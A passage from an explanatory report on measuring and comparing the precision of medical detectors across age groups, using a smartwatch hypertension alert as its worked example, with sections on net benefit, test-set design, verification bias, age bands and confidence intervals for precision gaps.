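Net benefit puts the good and harm of a detector on one scale. It counts true positives per person and subtracts false positives per person, multiplied by a weight w:

Net benefit = true positives/N − w × false positives/N

The weight w is the harm of a false positive relative to the good of a true positive. It corresponds to a threshold risk t, at which acting and not acting are equally good. At that risk, the expected good, t × 1, equals the expected harm, (1 − t) × w, so w = t/(1 − t). If a false positive does a quarter as much harm as a true positive does good, t is 20 per cent. It is then worth asking at most four healthy people to take a week of readings to find one person with hypertension.

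With the counts from the previous section, the alert gives 577 true positives and 662 false positives per 10,000 people under 30. Its net benefit is 0.0577 − 0.0662/4, or 0.04. For people aged 60 or over it is 0.1854 − 0.0424/4, or 0.17. An alternative is to ignore the watch and give everyone a cuff measurement. Everyone with hypertension then counts as a true positive and everyone else as a false positive, so the net benefit is 0.14 − 0.86/4, or −0.075, for people under 30 and 0.45 − 0.55/4, or 0.31, for people aged 60 or over.

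| Policy | Under 30 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Measure nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Measure people who get an alert | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Measure everybody | −0.08 | 0.31 |

For younger people, the watch's alert has a precision of 47 per cent and is the best of the three policies. For older people, its precision is 81 per cent, but measuring everybody is much better than relying on it. Comparing precision alone would wrongly suggest that the alert is more useful for older people.

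The predictive values explain this result. A younger wearer has a 9 per cent chance of hypertension without an alert and a 47 per cent chance with one. These figures lie on either side of the 20 per cent threshold, so the alert changes what the wearer should do. For an older wearer the figures are 34 and 81 per cent, both above the threshold, so the wearer should take a cuff measurement whether or not the watch gives an alert.

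Existing guidelines follow a similar pattern, recommending blood pressure screening every three to five years for adults under 40 without additional risk factors and every year from 40, according to University of Utah Health. If older people skipped these checks and relied on the watch instead of a cuff, the calculated net benefit would fall from 0.31 to 0.17, a loss equivalent to 14 true positives per 100 people.

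The weight w of one quarter is an assumption, and other values are reasonable. For younger people, the alert remains the best policy when w is between about 0.10 and 0.87. For older people, it is best when w is between about 0.52 and 4.4. If a false alarm did as much harm as a true alert did good (w = 1), the alert would be slightly worse than doing nothing for younger people but the best choice for older people. The calculation also assumes that everyone who gets an alert follows the advice and that the cuff measurement then finds every case. It doesn't count convenience as a benefit, although the watch works in the background over 30-day periods, according to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025), and the wearer doesn't have to do anything until an alert appears.

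### Comparing benefit between groups

Net benefit is a sound way to compare policies within one age group, but it is a poor way to compare groups. Measuring nobody has a net benefit of 0 for both young and old, even though it leaves 14 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other with undetected hypertension. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues designed subgroup net benefit to correct for this:

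Subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the group's prevalence, so 1 − p is the share of people without the disease. The factor λ (lambda) measures how much treatment helps, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it makes an ill person as well off as a healthy one. A group's score is 1 if nobody bears any burden from the disease, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

For the hypertension alert, suppose λ is 0.2 (an invented value). Before anyone wears a watch, the younger group scores 0.86 and the older group 0.55, a gap of 0.31. The alert raises the scores to about 0.87 and 0.58 and narrows the gap to 0.28. If every older person had a cuff measurement instead, their score would reach 0.61 and the gap would be 0.26. By this measure, the alert helps both groups and helps the worse-off group more, despite its 34-point precision gap.

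Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes over five years, using data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They took 15 per cent as the risk at which a prevention programme becomes worthwhile and set λ at 0.58, based on a trial of one such programme. Without a programme, white participants scored 9,801 per 10,000 and Asian participants 9,380. A model that included ethnicity raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48 (95 per cent confidence interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity raised Asian participants' score less because it underestimated their risk.

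In another test, treating a random 5 per cent of people narrowed the same gap by 25, but only by harming both groups with needless treatment. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would have counted that as progress, so a report has to give the scores as well as the gap.

With unlimited resources, a health service can choose the best policy for each group without making any other group worse off. When resources are short, it has to choose between the groups' interests. In a second test, on lung cancer screening, the researchers assumed that the service could scan only 3 per cent of people. Across the efficient ways of allocating those scans, the overall score varied by 0.8 per 10,000, while the score of the most deprived fifth of the population varied by 4.2. A service could therefore do noticeably more for the most deprived people while barely lowering the overall score.

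When subgroup net benefit is used to compare age groups, the term 1 − p is usually much larger than anything a detector can add, so the comparison mostly reflects older people's higher rate of illness. The change the detector makes in each group is more informative than the remaining difference between the groups.

### Minimum standards instead of parity

Matos and colleagues would require acceptable performance for every group rather than insist on equal performance regardless of the consequences. They point out that a gap of 0.10 in AUROC may mean something quite different when the groups score 0.90 and 0.80 than when they score 0.70 and 0.60. Minimum standards also give makers no reason to worsen a detector for one group to match another, because improving it for one group can violate parity but not a minimum standard.

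They don't say what the minimum should be, but net benefit suggests a way to set one. A flagged person's risk should be above the threshold t, or acting on the flag does more harm than good on average. An unflagged person's risk should be below t, or they need the follow-up test as well. If t is 20 per cent, PPV has to be at least 20 per cent and NPV at least 80 per cent in every group. The watch easily meets the PPV standard in both age groups. It meets the NPV standard for the young, at 91 per cent, but not for the old, at 66 per cent.

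A minimum standard still permits large inequalities above it. Matos and colleagues acknowledge that unequal benefit can be a problem even when every group benefits. Models tend to deteriorate after deployment as patients and practices change, and the group that gained least may be the first to suffer. That is a good reason to publish the gap as well as the pass or fail result, even if the makers have no duty to close it.

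### What is different about age

Age is a legitimate medical predictor, but some definitions of fairness would forbid a model from using it. *Towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) describes one of these, counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's prediction to stay the same if a sensitive attribute were changed. This makes little sense for age and hypertension, because a 65-year-old is about three times as likely as a 25-year-old to have undiagnosed hypertension. A model that ignored age would give at least one of them a less accurate estimate.

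Age also differs from race in that everyone's age changes. A young wearer who now gets less reliable alerts will get more reliable ones at 60 if the watch and the prevalence at each age stay the same. Norman Daniels, in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), argues that we should share health care between age groups as a prudent person would share it between the stages of one life. On this view, treating the young and the old differently need not treat any person worse than another, since each person is young and then old.

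The same arithmetic produces a precision gap between ethnic groups, but this argument doesn't apply there because nobody can expect to move from one group to the other. University of Utah Health gives the chance of hypertension after an alert as 75 per cent for non-Hispanic Black adults and 63 per cent for Hispanic adults. Adam Bress, the study's senior author, attributes the underlying differences largely to social conditions, which are themselves a matter of justice.

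The lifetime argument has limits. It assumes that the same arrangements last throughout a person's life, but people who are 70 today had no smartwatch at 25, and today's 25-year-olds will probably use something else at 70. It also assumes that everyone reaches old age, and some people don't. If a detector works badly for old people because its makers never tested it on them, that is still neglect, even if the makers will be old one day.

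Age also changes the harm of an error, raising some risks and lowering others. Missed hypertension in a 25-year-old can damage the heart and blood vessels for decades, but a stroke in the next few years is unlikely, and there will be many more chances to find the condition. An older person has fewer years ahead but a higher risk in each of them, so a delay of two or three years may matter more.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A cuff measurement is harmless at any age, although a week of worry may be harder on a young person who has never thought of themselves as ill. An invasive test may be much more likely to cause complications in a frail patient. If a false alarm led straight to medication, an older person might be at greater risk of dizziness and falls.

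Overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the patient, becomes more likely as life expectancy shortens. An overdiagnosed patient has the disease according to the reference standard, so the case counts as a true positive and raises precision. High precision among very old patients can therefore overstate how much the detector benefits them, especially for slow-growing cancers.

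Evaluators can represent these differences by giving each age group its own weight, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow both λ and the threshold to vary by group. Suppose that finding hypertension in a young person is worth twice as much as assumed above, because more years are at stake. The weight on a false alarm then falls from one quarter to one eighth. Measuring every young adult now does more good than harm, with a net benefit of 0.03, but the alert is still better, with a net benefit of 0.05. Suppose instead that a needless follow-up is twice as bad for older people, so that the weight on a false alarm in their group rises to one half. Measuring every older person then has a net benefit of 0.18, only slightly higher than the alert's 0.16.

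Using different weights for different ages conflicts with the principle of one risk, one treatment if that principle means a single threshold for everybody. But it fits the principle's purpose, which is to treat people the same when they can expect the same benefit. The weights need to be based on evidence about outcomes at each age. Otherwise they can be used to justify any gap the detector has.

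### Matching the criterion to the decision

The suggestions below apply to each age group separately. Where they call for a minimum, the harms of the particular follow-up determine its level.

| Decision that the detector informs | What to require | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to offer a cheap, safe second test, as with the hypertension alert | Minimum sensitivity, and more benefit than measuring nobody | PPV, so that flagged people know what an alert means at their age |
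| Whether to start a risky test or treatment directly after a flag | Minimum PPV, higher where complications are more likely | Sensitivity, to show how many cases the detector misses |
| Whether an unflagged person can skip the usual screening | Minimum NPV | Net benefit compared with screening everybody |
| How to treat a patient whose doctor sees a risk score | Calibration within groups | AUROC, to show that the score separates ill from healthy people |
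| Who gets a limited number of scans or places | Subgroup net benefit, with an explicit choice about how much priority the worst-off group gets | The share of each group selected |
| Whether to trust an evaluation whose labels depend on access to care | Better labels before any comparison of PPV or error rates | The share of each group flagged, as a warning sign |

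## Collecting test data that can show precision by age

Several of these requirements call for measuring precision at each age, which many test sets don't allow. A measured PPV applies to future patients only if the test set has a similar proportion of ill people and if flagged people of every age received the reference test.

### Samples with extra cases

Researchers who test a detector for an uncommon disease often recruit extra patients who have it, because a random sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity. This practice, called enrichment, need not change sensitivity or specificity, but it raises PPV. Take an invented detector with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and 1,000 people in each setting:

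| | Test set, 50% ill | Population, 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 50 |
| True positives | 400 | 40 |
| Healthy | 500 | 950 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
| PPV | 400/450 = 89% | 40/135 = 30% |

Enrichment can also hide a precision gap. If 5 per cent of young people and 50 per cent of old people have the disease, the real precision gap is 59 points. An evaluator who recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy people at each age will find 89 per cent precision in both groups and report no gap.

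Evaluators can correct this by recalculating PPV at the prevalence of each age group in the population that will use the detector. They can use Bayes' rule or, equivalently, weight the participants. Here each ill person counts as 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 of a person, and each healthy one as 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so 400 true positives and 50 false positives become 40 and 95. The prevalence has to come from outside the study and use the same definition of disease. That can be difficult for hypertension because, as University of Utah Health notes, many people's blood pressure differs between home and the doctor's office.

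A published PPV is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence at which it was measured. The FDA summary lists a PPV of 70.9 per cent for the watch's hypertension alert, at a prevalence of 31.4 per cent, and a PPV of 13.7 per cent for a device that detects a rare heart-muscle disease, at a prevalence of 0.2 per cent. The heart device is far better at telling ill people from healthy ones even though its PPV is lower. It has a specificity of 99.1 per cent and a likelihood ratio of about 76, compared with 5.35 for the hypertension alert.

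Recalculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same outside the study, which may not hold if the condition is more or less severe there. Apple's study had similar numbers of participants with stage 1 and stage 2 hypertension. The watch flagged 53.7 per cent of those with stage 2, the more severe kind, but only 29.6 per cent of those with stage 1. If three quarters of young people with undiagnosed hypertension were at stage 1 (an invented share), the watch's sensitivity for them would be about 36 per cent, and its precision for people under 30 would be 43 per cent instead of 47 per cent.

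The choice of healthy participants also affects measured precision. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, a South African study, excluded people who had no symptoms, a clear X-ray and no confirmatory test. A detector can easily classify most such people as healthy, so excluding them probably makes specificity look lower than it would in the whole population. A PPV recalculated from that specificity will then be too low.

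### The hypertension alert's validation study

Apple recruited adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, in two cohorts. One enrolled anyone without known risk factors, and the other enrolled people at higher risk because of past readings or other factors. For 30 days, participants wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and measured their blood pressure each morning and evening with an upper-arm cuff. Everyone used the cuff, whether or not the watch's algorithm flagged them, so the study avoided the common problem of testing only flagged people.

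Of the 2,229 people enrolled, 1,863 supplied enough data for the main analysis. The 31 per cent prevalence among them partly depends on how many people Apple chose to recruit into the raised-risk cohort. If it had recruited more people into that cohort, both prevalence and PPV would probably have been higher. Apple's paper doesn't give separate results for the two cohorts.

PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026), from Japan's device regulator, gives a PPV of 70.8 per cent (243 of 343 flagged participants), based on slightly different counts. Hypertension was more than twice as common among flagged participants as in the whole study, so an alert is informative for a 25-year-old. But she can't take 70.8 per cent as her own chance of having hypertension, because the figure pools all ages at the study's own prevalence. The estimate for Americans under 30 is 47 per cent.

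A 25-year-old also can't work out a better figure from the published results by age, because both regulators report only ratios. According to the FDA summary, sensitivity was 0.69 times as high in people under 60 as in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. Apple adjusted these ratios for differences in weight, blood pressure and other characteristics, so they compare younger and older people who are otherwise alike. She needs the unadjusted rates for people her age, and the under-60 band groups her with 59-year-olds. With four counts for her own age band (people with and without hypertension who did and did not get an alert), anyone could calculate its PPV at any prevalence.

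### When only flagged people get the reference test

A cuff is cheap and harmless, so Apple could give one to everybody. Biopsies and laboratory tests are harder to justify for people who seem healthy, and many studies offer them only to people with a positive result. These studies can still measure PPV, which concerns only flagged people, but they can't measure sensitivity properly because they don't find the missed cases among untested people. Statisticians call this error verification bias.

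Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with software that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis from 0 to 1. For most of the study, they asked only people scoring above 0.1 for a sputum sample. About 44,000 people scored lower. The sensitivity of a 0.5 threshold would be 79.1 per cent if 0.1 per cent of those people had tuberculosis, but 65.6 per cent if 0.3 per cent had it, the estimated national rate.

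Comparisons between age groups are even less reliable, because the rate of tuberculosis among untested people can change which group the detector appears to serve better. The sputum tests found 189 cases among people aged 40 or over and 193 among younger people, while 18,211 older and 25,675 younger people scored below 0.1. If 0.1 per cent of these older people and 0.3 per cent of the younger ones had tuberculosis, a threshold of 0.1 would catch roughly 91 per cent of older cases and 71 per cent of younger ones. With the two rates swapped, it would catch roughly 78 per cent of older cases and 88 per cent of younger ones.

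The usual correction, named after Begg and Greenes, requires reference results for some of the unflagged people. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, the detector flags 100. All 100 have the reference test, and 60 are ill. The researchers also test a random 90 of the 900 unflagged people and find 3 who are ill. Among the people tested, sensitivity is 60 of 63, or 95 per cent. The correction applies the rate of 3 in 90 to all 900 unflagged people, which gives 30 missed cases and a sensitivity of 60 of 90, or 67 per cent. PPV is 60 per cent either way. To compare sensitivity between age bands, the researchers need a random sample of unflagged people in each band.

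Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that this assumes that, among people with the same screening result, whether someone gets the reference test does not depend on whether they are ill. Their data also show that a correction can rest on very little evidence. They analysed 403 men who had three screening tests for prostate cancer, with a biopsy advised if any was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had detected a lesion. The correction applies his result to the other 220.

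Even with a proper random sample, a few cases can change the corrected sensitivity substantially. In the invented study, finding 2 ill people among the 90 instead of 3 would raise it to 75 per cent, and finding 4 would lower it to 60 per cent. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns against relying on such corrections when there are few false negatives.

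Random selection matters because doctors have reasons for choosing whom they test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had no such examination, their AUROC for predicting serious heart problems within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

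The two outcomes differ, so the drop is not a pure measure of selection. But Schubert and colleagues' explanation is convincing, and their simulations reproduce the effect. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive examination only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, worries the doctor. Patients examined despite a normal ECG can therefore have a high rate of disease, and a model can learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease. If doctors need less reason to examine a 70-year-old than a 30-year-old, this distortion will differ between the two ages. Evaluators should suspect this distortion whenever everyone in a test set had an invasive examination but the detector is meant for people who haven't.

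### Flagged people who are not followed up

PPV is free of verification bias only if every flagged person, or a random share of them, gets the reference test, and in ordinary use many don't. Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026), in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, studied people in Japan aged 60 or over with a home monitor that detects possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Of 1,700 people who got an alert, 399 reported visiting a clinic because of it within three months. The odds of a visit were 25 per cent lower for people under 65 than for older people.

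Cardiologists also reviewed the recordings and confirmed atrial fibrillation in 220 of the 1,700, a precision of 12.9 per cent. Within a year, only 115 people had a diagnosis from their own doctors. An evaluator who relied on those diagnoses would have put precision at 6.8 per cent.

This error creates a false gap if follow-up differs by age. Suppose 100 people are flagged in each of two age groups, half of them ill, and 80 of the older group and 40 of the younger go to a clinic. An evaluator who treats everyone without a diagnosis as healthy will report a precision of 40 per cent for the older group and 20 per cent for the younger. Leaving out people who never went gives the correct 50 per cent for both, but only if illness doesn't affect who goes. It may well affect this, since people in the Japanese study who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of a visit.

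A study should report the share of flagged people in each age band who have a reference result, because a difference in that share between bands is the warning sign. Better still, researchers can arrange the follow-up themselves, as in the cardiologists' review, instead of relying on patients to seek it.

### Less certain diagnoses at some ages

Complete follow-up doesn't help if the reference standard is unreliable at one end of the age range. Laboratory tests, for example, often fail to confirm tuberculosis in young children. *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis* (Carvalho, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tuberculosis detector on X-rays from 179 children in Brazil. Doctors had diagnosed tuberculosis in 61 of the children, but laboratory tests had confirmed only 25 of those cases.

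The detector's PPV was 38.2 per cent (13 of 34 flagged children) when measured against laboratory confirmation and 56.8 per cent (21 of 37) against a clinical score, at almost the same threshold. Changing the reference standard moved precision by nearly 19 points. Neither figure is clearly right, because laboratory tests miss real cases, and the clinical score awards points for what doctors see on the X-ray, so the score depends partly on the same image that the detector reads.

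The problem is worse in younger children. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* sorted 218 children under three in Mozambique into 10 with confirmed tuberculosis, 95 with unconfirmed tuberculosis and 113 who were unlikely to have it. Any PPV for that group would depend mainly on how the evaluator handled the 95 unconfirmed cases.

Evaluators have reason to distrust a precision gap if many cases in one age group are unconfirmed, or if the reference standard differs between children and adults. They can calculate the gap under each plausible standard. If the gap changes sign from one standard to another, the data don't show which group has the more reliable alerts.

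### Unusable recordings

Some people drop out of an evaluation because the device can't get a reading from them or they don't wear it enough. Apple's main analysis excluded 366 of the 2,229 participants, either for insufficient data or for major breaches of the protocol. The age distributions before and after these exclusions imply that they removed about 18 per cent of participants under 55 but only 11 per cent of those aged 65 or over. These estimates need some caution because percentages in the same table also imply that there were more women after the exclusions than before, which must be an error.

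The PMDA summary shows how the treatment of unusable data can affect results. It lists 83 people for whom the watch had insufficient data. The sensitivity calculation counts the 15 with hypertension as missed cases, but the specificity calculation leaves out the other 68. This doesn't affect PPV, because a watch without enough data gives no alert. PPV could still mislead if young people who wear a watch irregularly would get less reliable alerts than those who stayed in the analysis.

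A clear solution is to add a third row to the two-by-two table for people with no usable result, and to make a separate table for each age band. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* uses a third row for doubtful results from a breast cancer test and combines it with the Begg and Greenes correction.

### Children and the very old

For some ages there is hardly any data. Erdman, Heller and colleagues reviewed 180 public datasets of medical images in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025). Only 117 gave enough information about age to count the children, who made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, or under 1 per cent. The published version, which covered more than 200 datasets, found 6,026 children among 512,608 patients, or 1.2 per cent, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026).

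Children make up about 22 per cent of the US population, but they have fewer scans than adults. The 2025 review also compares their share of the image data with their 4 per cent share of imaging examinations in seven US health systems, which is a fairer comparison. The shortage of children's images varies by type of scan. The published study estimated that there were 6 adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray and 317 in CT.

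Of 16 datasets that reused images from earlier public collections, 8 left out ages that the original collections had included. Evaluators who find no ages in a dataset should therefore check where its images came from.

Erdman and colleagues also trained models on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then tested them on healthy children. Among children under 11, false positives were more common at younger ages, probably because a young child's heart naturally takes up more of the chest. The test exposed a serious fault, but it couldn't provide a realistic estimate of precision. None of the children had an enlarged heart, so every positive result was false and precision was zero by design. A realistic estimate would require testing children with the condition as well.

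Among older patients, the clinical evaluation of *MedImageInsight* (2024), a general model for medical images, included 610 people aged 61 to 80 but only 99 over 80. If a detector flagged a tenth of the oldest group, its precision for that group would be calculated from about ten people. Studies of wearable devices have a similar weakness because their volunteers are fairly young. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* gives average ages of 41, 35 and 47 for three large studies of irregular heart rhythm.

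Many evaluations don't report enough for readers to check for these gaps. A 2026 review found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology AI gave both demographic details and results by subgroup, according to Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*.

### Choosing the age bands

Many evaluations divide patients into two age groups. *FairMedFM* (2024), which compares the fairness of medical imaging models, splits most of its datasets at age 60, one at 50 and another at 75, mainly to balance the test set and keep enough patients in each group. This is a reasonable way to get stable estimates, but a boundary chosen this way has no particular medical meaning.

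A wide age band can hide much of a precision gap. Suppose 1,000 people under 30 and 3,000 people aged 30 to 59 use the smartwatch alert, and undiagnosed hypertension affects 14 per cent of those under 30 and 30 per cent (an invented figure) of those aged 30 to 59. If error rates are the same at all ages, precision is 47 per cent for people under 30 and 70 per cent for those aged 30 to 59. In a single band for everyone under 60, precision is 65 per cent, because people under 30 receive only a fifth of the alerts. Precision for people of 60 or over is 81 per cent, so the gap appears to be 16 points, less than half the 34 points between the youngest and oldest groups.

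Clinical cut-points avoid some of this because they are placed at ages where prevalence, treatment or screening advice changes. The age of 40, from which US guidelines recommend yearly blood pressure checks, would be a natural boundary for the watch. However, some of the resulting bands may contain few people. Bands with equal numbers of people avoid this, but their boundaries depend on who joined the study, which makes results hard to compare with other studies. For example, the top quarter of a young sample might cover ages 55 to 90.

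Equal numbers of people in each age group also don't give equal evidence about precision, because precision is measured only among the people flagged. At the alert rates expected in the US population, researchers would need about 800 people under 30 to get 100 alerts, but only about 440 people aged 60 or over. It therefore makes sense to choose clinically meaningful age bands first, then recruit enough people for each, with extra recruitment among the young.

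Researchers should choose the age bands before they see the results, or they can move a boundary until a gap appears or disappears. Apple specified its subgroups in advance, but its paper uses three different sets of bands. The paper divides the development data at ages 40 and 60, the validation participants at 55 and 65, and the results for the watch's performance at 60. Readers can't tell from the paper how many participants were in each of the two performance groups it compares.

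*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for problems to investigate further. An evaluation of precision by age can include both. A few age bands fixed in advance can provide the main result, while narrower bands show whether a band's average hides a problem. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (2026) divides the same skin images into two age bands and into four, with a separate band for people aged 80 or over.

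Narrow age bands often have too few patients. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives only the counts for any group of fewer than 30 patients. For precision, a similar rule should apply to the number of flagged patients, because six alerts are too few to estimate it well, even in a band of 300 people.

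## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Once evaluators have fixed the age bands and have a reference result for everyone flagged, they can quickly calculate the precision gap. Judging how far to trust it takes longer, because a 20-point gap can come from a real difference between young and old or from chance variation in a small number of alerts.

### From counts to a gap

Precision for each age band is the number of flagged people who have the disease divided by the total number flagged. Suppose 1,000 people under 30 and 1,000 people aged 60 or over wear the smartwatch, with the prevalences and error rates used earlier. The watch flags 124 younger people, 58 of whom have hypertension, and 227 older people, 185 of whom have it. Precision is 58/124, or 46.8 per cent, for the younger group and 185/227, or 81.5 per cent, for the older group.

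Another 1,000 people of each age would give slightly different figures. A 95 per cent confidence interval allows for this: if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true precision. The textbook version, called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured precision and n the number of people flagged. It breaks down in small samples and near 0 or 100 per cent. If all of eight alerts are correct, it runs from 100 to 100 per cent, as if eight alerts could prove that the detector never raises a false alarm. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

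[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 38.2 to 55.5 per cent for the younger group and 75.9 to 86.0 per cent for the older.

Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that the two most commonly used methods, the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap, were the least reliable, while the Wilson interval performed well. The choice matters mostly in narrow age bands with few cases. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap is small once there are about 50 cases.

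The gap is 81.5 − 46.8, or 34.7 points, and it needs an interval of its own. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe builds one from the two Wilson intervals. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* calls it "square-and-add", because it squares the distances from each estimate to its limit, adds them and takes the root:

lower limit = 34.7 − √((81.5 − 75.9)² + (55.5 − 46.8)²) = 24.4

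upper limit = 34.7 + √((86.0 − 81.5)² + (46.8 − 38.2)²) = 44.4

The gap is therefore 35 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 24 to 44. The simpler Wald method gives 25 to 45, which is close enough with this many flagged people. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly on groups of 5 to 50, and his own had better coverage than the simple ones.

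Some evaluators prefer the ratio of the two precisions, which here is 46.8/81.5, or 0.57, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.70 (calculated on the logarithm of the ratio and then converted back). The difference is easier to explain to patients, as the younger group has 35 more false alarms per 100 alerts than the older group. The ratio is more informative when precision is low in both groups. Precisions of 2 and 4 per cent are 2 points apart, but doctors have to follow up 50 people to find a case in one group and 25 in the other.

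These formulas don't apply if researchers enriched the sample and then recalculated PPV using an outside estimate of prevalence. In that case, the interval has to reflect the uncertainty in sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence estimate.

### The sample is the people flagged

With a tenth as many participants, rounding the expected counts to whole people gives almost the same gap and a far wider interval.

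| Participants per group | PPV under 30 | PPV 60 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58/124 = 47% (38 to 56) | 185/227 = 81% (76 to 86) | 35 points (24 to 44) |
| 100 | 6/13 = 46% (23 to 71) | 19/23 = 83% (63 to 93) | 36 points (5 to 62) |

If one more of the 13 younger people had turned out to have hypertension, the gap in the smaller study would have been 29 points, with an interval from −2 to 56. That interval includes zero, so a single blood pressure reading could change whether the study appears to have found a gap.

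As far as precision is concerned, a study of 100 young wearers is really a study of 13. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for the number of participants needed:

N = PPV² × (1 − PPV) / (SE² × prevalence × sensitivity)

SE is the standard error, about a quarter of the width of the 95 per cent interval. The suggested interval is no more than 10 points wide, which means a standard error of 2.55 points. For people under 30, with a prevalence of 14 per cent, a sensitivity of 41.2 per cent and a PPV of 47 per cent, the formula gives about 3,100 participants, of whom the watch would flag about 380. For people aged 60 or over, it gives about 1,020 participants and 230 flags. Apple's main analysis included only 340 flagged people of all ages, too few to meet this standard for the youngest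 band even if all of them had been under 30.

Whittle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. At one threshold its precision is also 47 per cent, but estimating that precision requires only 423 participants because the model flags about nine in ten of them, whereas the watch flags one young wearer in eight.

Even when both age groups meet the standard, the gap is still uncertain by about 7 points either way, because the errors in the two estimates combine. Detecting a small gap therefore requires a large number of alerts. The table shows how many people a detector has to flag in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that precision for older people is 80 per cent.

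| Younger people's true precision | True gap | Flagged people needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 79 |
| 70% | 10 points | 291 |
| 75% | 5 points | 1,091 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. The last row would require about 8,800 participants under 30, given the watch's alert rate for that age group.

*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for checking clinical risk models by subgroup, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. The true requirement is probably somewhat higher, because the paper's simulation gives only 73 per cent power at that size. Few clinical datasets come close to 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 subgroups in the paper's benchmark was that large; the median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest had 30.

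### When one patient moves the result by 11 points

In a very small age band, one patient can change the sensitivity substantially. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage and kept 154 of them for testing. Only 13 of those were over 50, and nine of the 13 had diabetes. The baseline logistic regression found five of the nine, a sensitivity of 56 per cent. Finding one more would have raised it to 67 per cent.

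Yata and colleagues then repeated the procedure with five other random splits of the data into training and test sets. Sensitivity for women over 50 ranged from 56 to 100 per cent. They had the lowest sensitivity of the three age groups in the main test set, but their average across the other five was the highest, at 74 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for women under 30.

Repeating the split reveals this instability without curing it, since the whole dataset contains only 81 women over 50. Precision in the main test set is no steadier. The study's counts for the baseline model give these results:

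| Age | Flagged | Of whom have diabetes | PPV (95% Wilson interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 19 | 10 | 53% (32 to 73) |
| 30 to 50 | 28 | 19 | 68% (49 to 82) |
| Over 50 | 8 | 5 | 63% (31 to 86) |

The highest and lowest precision are 15 points apart, and the interval for that gap runs from −12 to 41 points. Even that interval overstates the evidence for a gap, because it assumes the evaluator picked the two age bands before seeing the data.

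### Why the largest gap is biased upwards

A report that covers several age bands often summarises them by subtracting the lowest precision from the highest. Chance pushes some bands up and others down, and this summary picks out the extremes. Suppose a detector flags 240 people and its true precision is 70 per cent at every age. The real gap is zero, but the average measured gap depends heavily on how finely the evaluator divides the sample:

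| Age bands | Flagged people in each | Average gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 5 points |
| 4 | 60 | 12 points |
| 8 | 30 | 24 points |

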